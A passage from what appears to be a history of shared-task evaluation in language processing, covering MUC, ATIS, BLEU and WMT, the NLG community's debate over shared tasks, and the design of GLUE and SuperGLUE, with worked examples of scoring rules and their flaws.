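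They had also noticed that systems were drifting towards shallow methods, mostly local pattern matching. A pattern such as "X was kidnapped by Y" can copy two names into the right slots without any analysis of the rest of the report. This approach is sensible if the evaluation scores only filled slots.

These complaints are some of the better evidence that a format steered research. Language researchers in 1993 didn't need a program that knew the industry code for golf clubs, but teams added this feature because the template required it. The complaints don't show what the teams would otherwise have done with those six months, and Grishman and Sundheim had a reason to emphasize them because they were justifying a new design.

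In December 1993 DARPA brought researchers and officials together to plan MUC-6. They wanted to demonstrate components that would be useful at once in many subjects, to encourage systems that developers could move to a new subject in weeks, and to encourage work on deeper understanding. For this last goal they planned three tests of what happens inside a system before it fills any slots, and called them SemEval, for "semantic evaluation":

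- **Coreference.** The system marks the phrases that refer to the same thing. In "Mr. James says he framed it", it has to link "he" to Mr. James and "it" to the newspaper page in the sentence before.
- **Word senses.** For each noun, verb, adjective and adverb, the system picks the right meaning from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense.
- **Predicate-argument structure.** The system draws a tree showing the grammatical relations in a sentence, such as which noun is the subject of which verb.

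Unlike checking a filled template, these tests required agreement about how a program should arrive at its output, and the committee knew that not everyone would share its assumptions. A European study group had the same difficulty. In *Report of the Study Group on Assessment and Evaluation* (1995), Crouch, Gaizauskas and Netter point out that the output of an internal step like parsing depends on theory, so groups with different theories expect different outputs. They list four notations that a system might use for the meaning of a sentence. A system built as a neural network might have no separate parsing step.

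In the spring of 1994, volunteers, mostly veterans of earlier MUCs, tried out the specifications for all three tests by annotating a short newspaper article. For word sense, some of WordNet's distinctions were too fine for annotators to apply consistently. For predicate-argument structure, nearly every construction beyond simple clauses and noun phrases raised a new question that the group had to settle together. For coreference, the original plan included links between a part and its whole and between a set and its subsets, and the annotators had trouble identifying these links and telling them apart.

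That June the committee kept coreference and dropped predicate-argument structure and word senses. Grishman and Sundheim give two reasons. The problems with coreference looked the easiest to fix, since the committee could limit the test to phrases that refer to exactly the same thing. Coreference also mattered most for extraction. If an article names a company once and then calls it "the firm", a system has to connect the two to fill the slots. Most extraction systems did not build full predicate-argument structures, and word senses seldom caused trouble when every text was about the same narrow subject.

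The second reason is a little circular. The committee wanted the new tests because template filling was drawing people away from work on deeper understanding, but then chose among them partly by how much each would help with template filling. This is understandable, since the participants built extraction systems and could decline any test they didn't like.

Even the simplified coreference test was hard to define, and much of the effort that year went into defining the task. Grishman and Sundheim (1996), in *Message Understanding Conference-6*, remark that the organisers should have expected this, since philosophers have argued about reference for centuries. The scoring was more straightforward. It treats all the phrases that refer to one thing as a chain and counts the links needed to repair the system's chains. If the answer key has a chain of four phrases, three links hold it together.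 A system that finds two separate pairs needs one more link, so its recall is 2/3, and its precision is 1 because it made no false links. Only seven of the 16 participating groups entered the coreference test.

### Names

The committee also wanted a task that would work straight away, and chose one it called "named entity". A system marks every name of a person, organisation or place in a text, along with times, percentages and amounts of money. Annotators disagreed little, and the problems they found were fairly easy to resolve.

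Fifteen of the 16 groups entered. The best system had 96% recall and 97% precision. Grishman and Sundheim's *Design of the MUC-6 Evaluation* reports that nearly half the groups passed 90% on both measures, while their *Message Understanding Conference-6* reports that a majority did. All the texts came from the *Wall Street Journal*, which probably made the task easier. A couple of the systems soon became commercial products. Scores were already close to the ceiling the first time the test was run, so the organisers saw little point in running the same test again.

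Researchers nonetheless kept working on the topic, now called named entity recognition. The organisers had already suggested harder versions, with more varied texts, text in a single case, and languages other than English. By 2008 a separate line of work dealt with finding the names of genes and proteins in biology papers. The format was easy to reuse because a new set of texts needs only annotators who can recognise the names in them.

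Full template filling continued at MUC-6 with a simpler template about changes of company executives. Groups had four weeks to prepare, and most reached 40% to 50% recall and 60% to 70% precision, close to the best scores at earlier MUCs. This met the goal of moving systems quickly to new subjects. But most entrants used the same design, a series of pattern matchers that first find names and later find events. By 1995, the attempt to encourage deeper methods had not changed how people built extraction systems. Pattern matching may have been the best method anyone had, and the four-week deadline favoured methods that were quick to adapt.

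### Asking about flights

*Evaluation of Spoken Language Systems* (Price, 1990) explains why DARPA's speech researchers chose air travel as their common subject. Many people know how to plan a trip, the *Official Airline Guide* was a real database in wide use, and researchers could enlarge the task as their systems improved. The first version covered 11 cities and 765 flights, and a later one covered 46 cities and 23,457 flights.

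Laboratories collected questions by giving volunteers a problem to solve, such as fitting job interviews in two cities into three days. The volunteers thought they were talking to a computer. At first, two hidden people did the computer's work, one typing what the volunteer said and the other looking up the answer. Later, working systems did most of this.

Speech recognition was easy to score because its output is a string of words. But researchers had no agreed way to write down what a question means, so to score understanding they compared the answers that systems retrieved from a shared database. *Developing an Evaluation Methodology for Spoken Language Systems* (Bates, Boisen and Makhoul, 1990) explains that this required agreeing first on what the questions meant. The ATIS rules counted a snack as a meal, for example, and took a flight "between" two cities to go from the first to the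 second. By 1993 these rules filled about ten pages, enough to settle the interpretation of some 10,000 utterances.

The first scoring rule set only a minimum. An answer had to contain the facts requested, and the rule did not penalise extra details about the right flight. Bates and colleagues noticed that a system could print the airline, times, airports and meals for every flight anyone mentioned, and be marked correct whether the question was about arrival time, destination or meals. From a trial in October 1991, the organisers also set a maximum, so a correct answer had to include everything in the minimal answer and nothing beyond the maximal one.

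They also had to decide how bad a wrong answer is. For several years they used:

weighted error = % unanswered + 2 × % wrong

A system that gets 80 of 100 questions right, answers 12 wrongly and declines 8 has a weighted error of 8 + (2 × 12) = 32%. If it had declined the 12 as well, its error would have been 20%, so the rule rewarded systems for declining to answer when unsure. In an experiment with one system, users noticed an error before their next question 90% of the time, which suggested a weight for wrong answers nearer 1.25 than 2. The organisers dropped the weighting for the December 1993 test.

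### What the scoring left out

In 1990 ATIS scored only questions that made sense on their own. Bates and colleagues list what it excluded: questions that depended on an earlier one, vague or badly garbled questions, requests for information not in the database, questions about the system itself, and anything from a volunteer who was trying to break it. Over the next two years the organisers added questions that depended on context, such as "Which of those flights are non-stop?" They labelled the rest "class X", or unevaluable, and used it to test speech recognition but not understanding.

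Hirschman, Bates and colleagues (1992), in *Multi-Site Data Collection for a Spoken Language Corpus*, show how the labelling worked on one conversation. A volunteer asks for morning flights from Pittsburgh to Boston, which is evaluable. The next question, about classes of service on "flight U S seven thirty", breaks off before the end of the flight number, so it goes into class X. The third question, "are there meals on that flight", is clear, but it also goes into class X because it depends on the broken one. The volunteer then asks about meals on US 732. This question is evaluable, and either "yes" or a list of meals is accepted as an answer.

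The annotators had labels for many such cases, including "hopelessly-vague", "uncooperative" and "unanswerable" in the Linguistic Data Consortium's ATIS2 specification files (1991). Under the same specification, any utterance with more than six possible interpretations was also unevaluable.

Class X made up 24% of the annotated training questions in *Multi-Site Data Collection and Evaluation in Spoken Language Understanding* (1993), by Hirschman, Bates and colleagues. In the November 1992 test, it made up 328 of the 1,002 utterances, ranging from 17% of those recorded at MIT to more than 55% of those from AT&T. Dahl, Bates and colleagues report in *Expanding the Scope of the ATIS Task* (1994) that the overall share had fallen to 192 of 965 by December 1993. They think the differences between laboratories came largely from the problems that each one set its volunteers.

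Leaving out garbled speech is reasonable, but the format's effect on conversation is harder to defend. If someone asks for flights to Boston without naming a starting point, a good travel agent asks where they are leaving from. MIT's system already did this when it collected data. In the evaluation, though, only a database answer could be correct, so asking a question counted as a wrong answer. User replies that made sense only as answers to the system's question were unevaluable. Hirschman and colleagues, who ran the evaluation, wrote in 1993 that it "actively discourages experimentation" with this kind of shared control, known as mixed initiative.

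They also doubted the scoring because a system could misunderstand a user and still get full marks. If a user asks about Tuesday and the system recognizes "Wednesday", it still retrieves the right flights when every flight runs daily, but the user sees the wrong day and reasonably rejects the answer. A second concern was that the recordings contained people repeating themselves to correct mistakes made by the system that collected the data. A different system wouldn't have made the same mistakes, but it still had to process the corrections.

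Several laboratories dealt with this by letting their demonstration systems diverge from the ones they entered in the tests. This is evidence against a strong version of the steering argument, because the laboratories kept building things that the evaluation couldn't score. But they then had two systems to maintain, which seems likely to have required the kind of choice Hirschman and colleagues described when they wrote that evaluation procedures "force research choices in a world of limited resources".

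In October 1992 the organisers tried an evaluation with live users. Each of five laboratories recruited eight people, who each tried to solve four travel problems with its system. The organisers recorded participants' time, whether they found a valid solution and how satisfied they were, while reviewers judged each of the system's replies, including any questions. Two reviewers agreed about 90% of the time. But the participants differed between laboratories, as they did in TREC's Interactive Track, and some failed to finish or ignored the instructions. By 1994 the organisers had stopped actively developing this kind of test, although they thought it might be useful later.

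### Where the researchers went

Researchers can rarely check what happened to a field after an evaluation ended. Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky (2012) did so in *Towards a Computational History of the ACL*, using the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which holds most of the main conference papers on language processing. Their collection had about 13,000 papers by 11,000 authors from 1965 to 2008, but they dropped the papers from before 1980 because there were so few.

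They first sorted the papers by subject into 100 topics with a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Two senior researchers named the topics and threw out 27 meaningless ones, such as a topic made up of pronouns. A paper belonged to a topic if the model attributed at least a tenth of the paper to it, and an author belonged to the topics of their papers. Most papers had one or two topics.

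For every year, Anderson and colleagues counted how many people had published in each pair of topics. They then compared the years with one another and grouped those with similar patterns, which gave four epochs:

- **1980 to 1988:** work on grammar, meaning, dialogue and early language understanding.
- **1989 to 1994:** the years of MUC, ATIS and DARPA's workshops.
- **1995 to 2001:** a transition in which no year closely resembled any other.
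- **2002 to 2008:** a settled period of statistical work on translation, parsing, sentiment and other topics.

Anderson and colleagues next tracked how researchers moved between topics, counting how many who published on one topic in a three-year period published on another in the next. Researchers moved into the government-sponsored topics around 1989, and these topics dominated the early 1990s. People from MUC then began to move into a group of topics that at first consisted mostly of evaluation metrics and experimental methods, and later included statistical parsing. Named entity recognition appeared soon afterwards, and the first people to publish on it had worked on MUC. Anderson and colleagues describe the evaluations as a bridge from the older linguistic topics to modern statistical ones.

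They also measured how many people stayed in the field. For two neighbouring three-year periods, they divided the number of authors who published in both by the number who published in either. If each period has 100 authors and 60 appear in both, the result is 60/140, or 0.43. This measure jumped when the evaluations began and dropped when they ended, but stayed above its 1980s level.

After the evaluations and workshops ended, authors largely stopped publishing on the evaluated topics. To see who had left, Anderson and colleagues looked at the 50 most prolific authors whose first paper in the archive dates from 1989. Half were speech recognition researchers, and 16 of those 25 never published at the ACL's conferences again after the evaluations. The other nine kept publishing there, mostly by moving from speech towards text.

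These numbers probably overstate how sharply people's interests changed. The topic for MUC has "MUC", "template" and "slot" among its most typical words, and the one for ATIS has "flight", "DARPA" and "workshop". A researcher who kept extracting facts from news reports after MUC but stopped calling them slots would appear to have changed topic. The archive also mostly omits speech researchers' own conferences. Chrupała (2023), in *Putting Natural in Natural Language Processing*, finds that papers with speech-related titles peaked at 20% of the archive in 1989, and traces the peak to the proceedings of one DARPA workshop with 79 papers. Many of the 16 may have returned to the speech conferences and continued the same work.

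### The format or the money

Anderson and colleagues presume that people came for the funding. This is plausible, since DARPA strongly encouraged the researchers it funded to attend the workshops, and people left when the programme ended. But the study can't separate the effect of the format from that of the funding, because its government-sponsored topics involved both.

The later history of the ATIS data suggests that funding attracted researchers more than the evaluation format did. The recordings and answer keys remained available after the programme ended. The Linguistic Data Consortium distributes the December 1994 test, with 981 utterances and the instructions for scoring them. Anyone could have kept competing without a grant, as search researchers did with old TREC collections. If the format had been the main attraction, one would expect more researchers to have done so by 2008, although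 the topic model may have classified some later work as general dialogue research.

At MUC-6, fifteen groups entered the test on names and seven entered the test on coreference. The two tests had the same funder, kind of text and date, but the names test was easier to specify, so we would expect more groups to enter it if formats steer effort. However, finding names is also easier and more immediately useful than resolving coreference, and either would be reason enough for groups to prefer it.

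MUC-6 dropped word senses and predicate-argument structure, but leaving them out of one prominent evaluation did not hold them back for long. In the data from Anderson and colleagues, research on word senses grew soon after research on named entities. Predicate-argument structure came back in the 2000s as semantic role labelling, the task of marking who did what to whom. The words that identify these topics include WordNet, PropBank and FrameNet, shared resources in which people had recorded word meanings or sentence structure by hand. Perhaps both topics needed shared data before they could grow, or perhaps enough people cared about them to make the data.

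Mixed initiative is a better test of the format's influence, because DARPA later funded spoken travel planning again under different rules. Its Communicator project began in 1999 (Levin, Narayanan and colleagues, *The AT&T-DARPA communicator mixed-initiative spoken dialog system*, 2000). *DARPA communicator dialog travel planning systems*, by Walker, Aberdeen and colleagues, describes a shared trial of nine systems in June 2000. All nine used some form of mixed initiative, which ATIS would have marked as an error. Speech recognition had since improved, and DARPA may have asked for conversational systems from the start, in which case the new format followed from what the funder wanted. Still, a lack of technology can't fully explain why ATIS left out mixed initiative in the early 1990s, because MIT's system was already asking people where they wanted to leave from.

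## BLEU in translation, and text generation's late move to shared tasks

MUC and ATIS scored facts, such as a name in a slot or a list of flights. Machine translation systems produce sentences, most of which could be translated well in many ways, so no answer key can list every good translation. Bilingual judges can grade translations, but they are slow and expensive. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published a cheaper method called BLEU, in which a program compares a system's output with a human translation. Translation researchers soon adopted it. Researchers in natural language generation (NLG), whose programs turn data such as weather readings into text, had no shared task until 2007, and they argued about whether they wanted one.

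### How BLEU works

An n-gram is a run of n words. BLEU starts from the n-gram precision pₙ, the share of the output's n-grams that also appear in the human translation, which researchers call the reference. An n-gram earns credit at most as many times as the reference contains it, so writing "the the the" doesn't help. Precision alone would favour very short outputs, since a system could return only the words it was sure of. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the length of the output, c, and the length of the reference, r:

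BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

N is nearly always 4, but N = 2 is enough to see how the score behaves. Take the nine-word reference "the patient must not take the tablets with milk" and two possible outputs:

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the patient must take the tablets with milk | 8/8 | 6/7 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| never swallow the pills with milk | 3/6 | 1/5 | 0.61 | 0.19 |

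The first output reverses the instruction, yet it scores more than four times as high as the second, which conveys the instruction correctly. All eight words of the first output are in the reference, and "must take" is its only bigram that isn't. The second output is penalized for "never", "swallow" and "pills", and again for being three words shorter than the reference. With N = 4, the scores would be 0.61 and 0.

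ROUGE, a family of measures for summaries, also counts shared n-grams, but its basic form divides by the number of n-grams in the reference, which makes it a kind of recall. It has the same weakness, and with bigrams the two outputs would score 6/8 and 1/8.

Researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set. If two systems drop negations and choose unexpected synonyms about equally often, the effects on their scores roughly cancel out, and the better system will usually score higher. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) considers BLEU's agreement with human judgments reasonable and calls the metric, on the whole, "a boon to the community".

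BLEU's errors are less likely to cancel out when the systems being compared work differently. A system built from hand-written rules may choose correct words that human translators seldom use, while a statistical system learns its phrasing from human translations. *Shared-task Evaluations in HLT* (Belz and Kilgarriff, 2006) reported that researchers outside statistical translation strongly disliked BLEU because it favoured statistical systems.

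### One metric in 769 papers

Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, examined 769 papers from the main ACL conferences between 2010 and 2020 that compared the quality of at least two translation systems. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of them. In 74.3% it was the only evidence of quality, with no other metric or human evaluation, and that share was 82.1% in 2019 and 2020.

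Researchers proposed at least 108 alternatives to BLEU during the decade, with evidence that these agreed better with human judges, but 89% of them never appeared in the conference papers except in the ones that introduced them. Marie and colleagues suppose that researchers kept using BLEU because they wanted to compare their results with earlier work, or found a difference in BLEU easier to interpret. Some reviewers also insisted on it. One was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported scores from another metric, METEOR, but not from BLEU.

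The choice of metric sometimes decided which system came first. At the 2020 round of WMT, the field's annual evaluation, NiuTrans led the Japanese-to-English task with a BLEU score of 26.6 on the usual 100-point scale, against 25.5 for a system from Tohoku University and its partners. On chrF, which compares runs of characters instead of words, the two were almost level, with Tohoku just ahead, and the human judges ranked Tohoku first. Most papers would have treated a 1.1-point BLEU lead as proof of a better system.

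Papers also became less likely to test whether a lead could be due to chance. Even in 2011, the best year, only 65% ran a significance test, and the share fell sharply after 2016. To show why the size of a gap isn't enough to establish a real difference, Marie and colleagues replaced one sentence of the Tohoku output with a single word repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7, a huge drop by the field's standards, but a significance test found no reliable difference.

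By 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers compared their own scores with numbers copied from earlier papers. Post had already shown why such comparisons are often invalid even when the papers use the same metric. Software has to split text into units called tokens before it can count n-grams, and different programs split it differently. One program keeps "rich-text" whole and another splits it into "rich" and "text", so the same translation produces different n-grams and a different score.

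Post scored one system's output in 12 language directions with several common BLEU settings. The gap between the lowest and highest score averaged about one point and reached 1.8 for German to English, which is more than the improvement many papers claimed. Post also tried to determine which settings seven influential papers had used but couldn't for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The test data was ambiguous too, since the popular English-to-German set from 2014 exists in one version with 2,737 sentences and another with 3,004.

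To fix this, Post released a program called SacreBLEU. It downloads the reference itself so that users never alter it, applies the tokenisation that WMT uses, and prints a line recording the settings. Post followed the example of research on parsing, the grammatical analysis of sentences, where people had compared scores safely for decades because everybody used the same scoring program. But sharing a program does nothing to improve the metric. Belz and Kilgarriff had earlier written that parsing researchers no longer accepted their standard measure but had no organisation through which to agree on another.

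Marie and colleagues found that SacreBLEU was spreading by 2020 but still far from universal. In 2019 and 2020, 38 papers (17.4%) relied on BLEU alone, copied some of the scores, used neither SacreBLEU nor a significance test, and compared systems that used different data. If these researchers avoided newer metrics to keep their results comparable, they gave up better measurements for comparisons that were unsound anyway.

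Researchers kept using BLEU despite knowing its faults. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 192 papers on evaluation problems from the ACL's archive and found that 90 were about metrics. The translation papers are therefore good evidence that a shared metric can survive long after a field knows its faults. They are weaker evidence that BLEU changed what people studied, because Marie and colleagues recorded how researchers measured translations, not which problems they worked on. Belz and Kilgarriff thought BLEU had revived the American government's translation evaluations, but they credited translation's rise from "a backwater" to methods that learn from large collections of text, which spread in the same years.

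### What WMT uses now

WMT kept using human judges during the years when most conference papers did not. Other researchers borrowed its test sets and an automatic metric but left out the human evaluation, which cost more.

In 2025 the organisers compared 60 systems, too many for people to grade in every language. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports that they first narrowed the field with five automatic measures, which did not include BLEU. Two were language models that graded translations, and three were neural networks trained to predict human judgments. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody had shown that the newer measures worked, the organisers used chrF++, an extension of chrF. Human annotators then evaluated about 18 systems per language pair. For most pairs, they marked each error as minor or major and gave each passage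 a score from 0 to 100.

Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human annotators placed it well below the best systems. Kocmi and colleagues also found that the automatic measures often gave conflicting results for individual paragraphs. In 24% of cases, two measures' rankings of the same translation differed by at least 60% of the field. Some entrants had also used one of the organisers' grading methods to train their systems, which raises the circularity problem that Clarke and Dietz demonstrated for search.

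Human translations are no longer a reliable standard either, since they were in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs that people graded. Soboroff's objection to answer keys in search therefore also applies to BLEU, which can't give a translation a higher score for improving on the reference.

For 2026, WMT (2026) announced that people would grade every system except obviously broken ones, and that it would publish no preliminary automatic ranking. It also planned to leave many language pairs without a human reference. Annotators would grade by comparison, which *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes as evaluating multiple translations at once. The organisers' results paper, which *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites, is subtitled "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale", so the comparative grading evidently went ahead. WMT (2026) now ranks automatic measures in a separate event, by how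 closely they agree with the human scores.

The organisers had good reason to keep automatic judges out of the main ranking. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, entered in all 23 language directions, that writes several translations of each passage and has language models choose between them in pairs. Ranking such entrants with similar models would have brought back the circularity problem.

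In the 2026 task, systems also had to follow instructions, such as using a formal tone, keeping to a glossary or returning a valid web page. A word-overlap score would not directly measure whether a system had followed most of these instructions.

### The argument of 2006 and 2007

NLG researchers were already testing their systems on people when they began to argue about shared tasks. Belz and Reiter (2005), in *Evaluation in NLG*, mention 72 expert readers who judged a program's weather forecasts better than human-written ones. But each group tested only its own system, or several versions of it. Anja Belz wrote in 2007 that the field had just two sets of results comparing independently built systems, so researchers did not know which techniques generally worked better.

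Belz and Kilgarriff thought this was why NLG had failed to build on its own work. They described a shrinking field with little funding, virtually no commercial use and few ties to the rest of language processing. They argued that shared tasks had brought other fields new people and quick progress, partly because competitions "make the field look like a game". After surveying 17 earlier efforts, they suggested starting with a simple task that researchers recognised as their own and making it harder over time, as TREC had done. In their view, SemEval had collapsed mainly because it was too ambitious.

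Belz and Kilgarriff expected the input to cause the most trouble in NLG, because NLG systems start from all sorts of data and internal notations, whereas a translation system receives a sentence. They proposed using data that already exists, such as weather readings, as the input and a written forecast as the output. Each group could then represent the information however it liked in between. They wanted people, rather than BLEU, to judge the first shared tasks because they thought existing metrics were unlikely to suit NLG.

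Scott and Moore (2006), in *An NLG evaluation competition?*, replied with eight reasons for caution. Several rest on the claim that NLG isn't one task. NLG systems wrote letters, captions, technical documents and replies in conversation, and what mattered most was whether each text suited its purpose. Scott and Moore also wrote that any agreed input would favour some theories over others and limit which ones the field could test. Some researchers, for example, wanted the input to mark which information was new to the reader, while others had no component that could supply this.

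They also doubted that the successes elsewhere would transfer. TREC, ATIS and BLEU had "literally millions of U.S. dollars" behind them, and nobody had offered NLG that much. As a warning, they cited DARPA's Communicator project, saying many people would claim that dialogue researchers had learned virtually nothing from it about building better systems. They gave no evidence for this reported opinion. Their point about metrics was better supported, since several recent papers had shown that BLEU scores could agree poorly with human judgments.

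Using natural data answers only part of the objection about input. In a shorter version of their paper, Scott and Moore considered reports on the stock market. Some researchers would start from raw prices, while others would say that picking the important events is data analysis, not text generation. But a system that picks the wrong events will write a worse report however good its prose is, so a single score would mix the ability to pick events with the ability to write. Belz preferred to begin with smaller components that many systems needed.

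The two sides also disagreed about how much harm a mistake would do. Belz thought it would do little because shared tasks were cheap to run and an unsuccessful one "tends to quietly go away". Scott and Moore feared that too many people would waste their efforts on invalid evaluations. BLEU's later history gives some support to Scott and Moore. Although tasks that attract nobody may well disappear, a flawed measure can stay in use for years once most of the field has adopted it.

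Ehud Reiter took a middle position at the *Workshop on Shared Tasks and Comparative Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* (2007). Colleagues in search had told him that TREC narrowed their field in the 1990s, leaving academics with little interest in methods that the shared tasks couldn't use, such as Google's page ranking. This account is second-hand, and TREC did later test web links, but it shows that worries about steering influenced how NLG designed its tasks. Reiter suggested one-off evaluations, each scored in several ways, instead of an annual competition. Using several methods would show how well they agreed and make it harder to declare a winner.

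At the workshop described in *Shared Tasks and Comparative Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, Dale and White asked the audience three times to rate the idea of a shared task from 1 to 10. The audience was about evenly split in the morning. Support dipped slightly after the cautious talks and returned to roughly its earlier level after the specific proposals, although some people said they had changed their minds.

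On the second day the organisers assumed that the enthusiasts would go ahead anyway, and asked the sceptics to write down what a good evaluation would need. Scott joined this group. Moore worked on a proposal in which a person moves through a virtual world, following instructions that a system generates. Scores could include whether the person finishes the task and how long it takes. Systems could use any internal notation, and nobody would need to write a reference text. This avoids several of the objections Moore had raised, but it requires recruiting people for every test.

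The first task to run was easier to specify. It asked systems to choose which attributes to mention in referring expressions, the phrases that pick out one thing among several, such as "the large red chair". The workshop's planners thought this was the most suitable topic because many people worked on it and broadly agreed on what the problem was. They had run a pilot by September 2007. Mellish and Scott, in *NLG Evaluation*, had warned that the most useful shared tasks are not necessarily the easiest to run.

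This choice resembles the one made at MUC-6, where the organisers kept the tests they could define most easily. But groups in six countries had presented papers on referring expressions at one conference in 2006, before the task existed, so if more papers followed, the new format would be only one possible reason.

### What followed

Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, traces the field's evaluation habits through papers at its main conference. In 1990 none of the conference's 25 papers contained a quantitative test of a hypothesis. One paper proposed combining two kinds of grammar and argued, without numbers, that the result handled certain sentences better. By 2000 there were 38 papers with a mixture of human ratings, automatic metrics and tests of whether texts helped readers with a task. NLG had moved towards experiments years before it had a shared task.

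By 2010 natural language generation (NLG) researchers had accepted shared tasks, and many of the conference's 37 papers were entries to one. Elsewhere in the field, translation papers were expected to report BLEU and summarisation papers ROUGE, and human evaluation had become unusual at the ACL's conferences apart from WMT. NLG researchers insisted on keeping human evaluation, and could cite research suggesting that automatic metrics were unreliable for their texts. Most asked people either to rate texts on a scale or to rank several texts. This account comes from Reiter, who took part in these events and sympathised with human evaluation, but Marie and colleagues' counts support its description of translation.

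Keeping human evaluation didn't solve NLG's problems. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2023) reports that NLG evaluations have many known flaws and that improved methods are rarely widely adopted. Reiter adds that many experiments are badly designed or impossible to repeat. Language models now write so fluently that readability ratings are less informative, and paid online raters sometimes have a chatbot do the rating. More studies therefore ask experts to mark specific errors. Some studies come from outside the field, including a medical study in which chatbots did much worse with real people than with simulated ones. Many researchers also use language models as judges without checking that they work for the texts being evaluated.

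### Whether it helped to be late

NLG researchers benefited from waiting because they could watch other fields first. Before NLG had settled on a format, Scott and Moore cited BLEU's failures, Reiter cited TREC's possible narrowing, and Belz and Kilgarriff planned around SemEval's collapse. Other fields' experience probably made NLG researchers less willing to adopt a single automatic score.

But NLG might have kept its human judges no matter when it adopted shared tasks. It already had a tradition of testing texts on readers, who can show whether a weather forecast or a letter to a patient serves its purpose. Translation had an obvious input and a large supply of existing human translations, which made automatic comparison much easier to set up. These differences could explain most of the gap in how the two fields evaluated their systems.

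The size of each field and the cost of human evaluation may explain some of the rest. In 2007, Reiter put attendance at recent NLG conferences at about 50 people, and reviewers can maintain a norm more easily in a community that small. NLG's main conference grew only from 37 papers in 2010 to 46 in 2020, while the yearly number of translation papers in Marie and colleagues' sample roughly doubled. Translation also had more systems to compare, which made human evaluation more expensive.

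It is even harder to estimate how much NLG lost by waiting. For years, its researchers didn't know which of their techniques worked better. An earlier shared task might have shown them, but it might also have drawn a small field into work on whichever component was easiest to score. Comparing NLG with translation can't settle the question, because the two fields differed in much more than when they adopted shared tasks.

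By 2026, when a field had adopted shared tasks mattered less than one might expect. WMT, central to machine translation, which had relied on BLEU, planned to have people grade nearly every entrant, while many NLG researchers were using automatic judges they hadn't checked. WMT could do this partly because Google, Microsoft, Tencent and other sponsors helped pay for its translations and human evaluation.

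## GLUE and SuperGLUE, choosing tasks that fit one simple format

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, avoided the scoring problems of translation and text generation by choosing tasks in which the system writes nothing. It combined nine existing English datasets. In every task the system reads one sentence or a pair. In eight tasks it returns a label, such as "grammatical" or "ungrammatical", and in the ninth it rates the similarity of two sentences from 1 to 5. A website ranked systems by their average score over all nine.

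GLUE's nine tasks range from film reviews to logical inference, but they share one form of input and output. A team could therefore enter all nine with one general model and a small output layer for each task. Apart from the shared format, GLUE did not restrict how a system worked.

### Recasting a reading test

Some datasets had to change to fit the format. One was SQuAD, in which a system reads a question and a Wikipedia paragraph, then marks the words in the paragraph that answer the question. If the question is "Where was Marie Curie born?" and the paragraph is "Marie Curie was a physicist. She was born in Warsaw.", the system should mark "Warsaw". GLUE's version pairs the question with one sentence at a time and asks whether that sentence contains the answer, so the correct label is "no" for the first sentence and "yes" for the second.

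A system can now get full marks without identifying which word is the answer. It also no longer sees the rest of the paragraph, so it can't check that "she" is Curie. But Wang and colleagues point out that the change made the test harder in other ways. In the original, systems could assume that the paragraph always contained an answer, and could often find it by looking for words shared by the question and the text.

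The Winograd Schema Challenge lost more when GLUE converted it to sentence pairs. The original tests common sense with sentences like "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset" and asks who "he" is. GLUE asks whether "Jim was so upset" follows from that sentence, and asks the same about "Kevin was so upset" as a separate item. A system that says yes to both gets one item right without choosing between Jim and Kevin. Wang and colleagues warn that scores on this version don't correspond systematically to scores on the original. They also left out two rounds of an annual inference competition because the data did not fit the format.

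### The admission rules for SuperGLUE

Systems caught up with GLUE within about a year, and most of the same team built a harder suite of eight tasks. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, asked the field for proposals, received about 30, and published the criteria they used to choose:

- The task tests understanding of English text.
- Current systems can't do it, but most college-educated English speakers can.
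- An automatic metric exists that agrees well with human judgments.
- Public training data already exists.
- The input and output are preferably simple.
- The licence allows research use and redistribution.

The rule on metrics excluded some text generation tasks, which the paper attributes to known problems with BLEU and ROUGE. The rule on simple formats was meant to stop teams from building a special model for each task. It counted against QuAC, a set of questions asked in conversation, and STREUSLE, which labels words and phrases throughout a sentence. For the reading test, the organisers chose MultiRC over the popular kind in which systems mark the answer in the text, partly because MultiRC's format was closer to that of the other tasks.

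These rules exclude most dialogue and long answers such as summaries and explanations. They also exclude questions with several good answers, unless somebody lists the candidates beforehand. MultiRC provides such a list, and the system marks each candidate true or false. Systems can't ask the user for clarification at all, whereas ATIS counted such questions as errors.

It is hard to tell how much the format rules affected which tasks were chosen. The paper says that many proposals failed on licensing, complex formats or difficulty, but gives no counts. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, recall that the large majority of submitted tasks were dropped because the BERT model already did as well as paid online workers. Bowman helped build both suites, so this account is first-hand, and difficulty probably removed more proposals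 than format did. But the format rules may have kept some researchers from proposing dialogue or summarisation tasks at all.

### Passing the human baseline

BERT, which Google released in 2018, first learns from large amounts of unlabelled text, a stage called pretraining. Researchers then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of a particular task. Models of this kind soon scored so high on GLUE and SuperGLUE that the two suites could measure little further progress.

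| Date | Suite | System | Score | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | GLUE | Organisers' best baseline | 70.0 | 87.1 (measured in 2019) |
| 24 May 2019 | GLUE | A variant of BERT | 83.9 | 87.1 |
| Early July 2019 | GLUE | XLNet | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| May 2019 | SuperGLUE | BERT with extra training | 71.5 | 89.8 |
| October 2019 | SuperGLUE | T5 | 88.9 | 89.8 |
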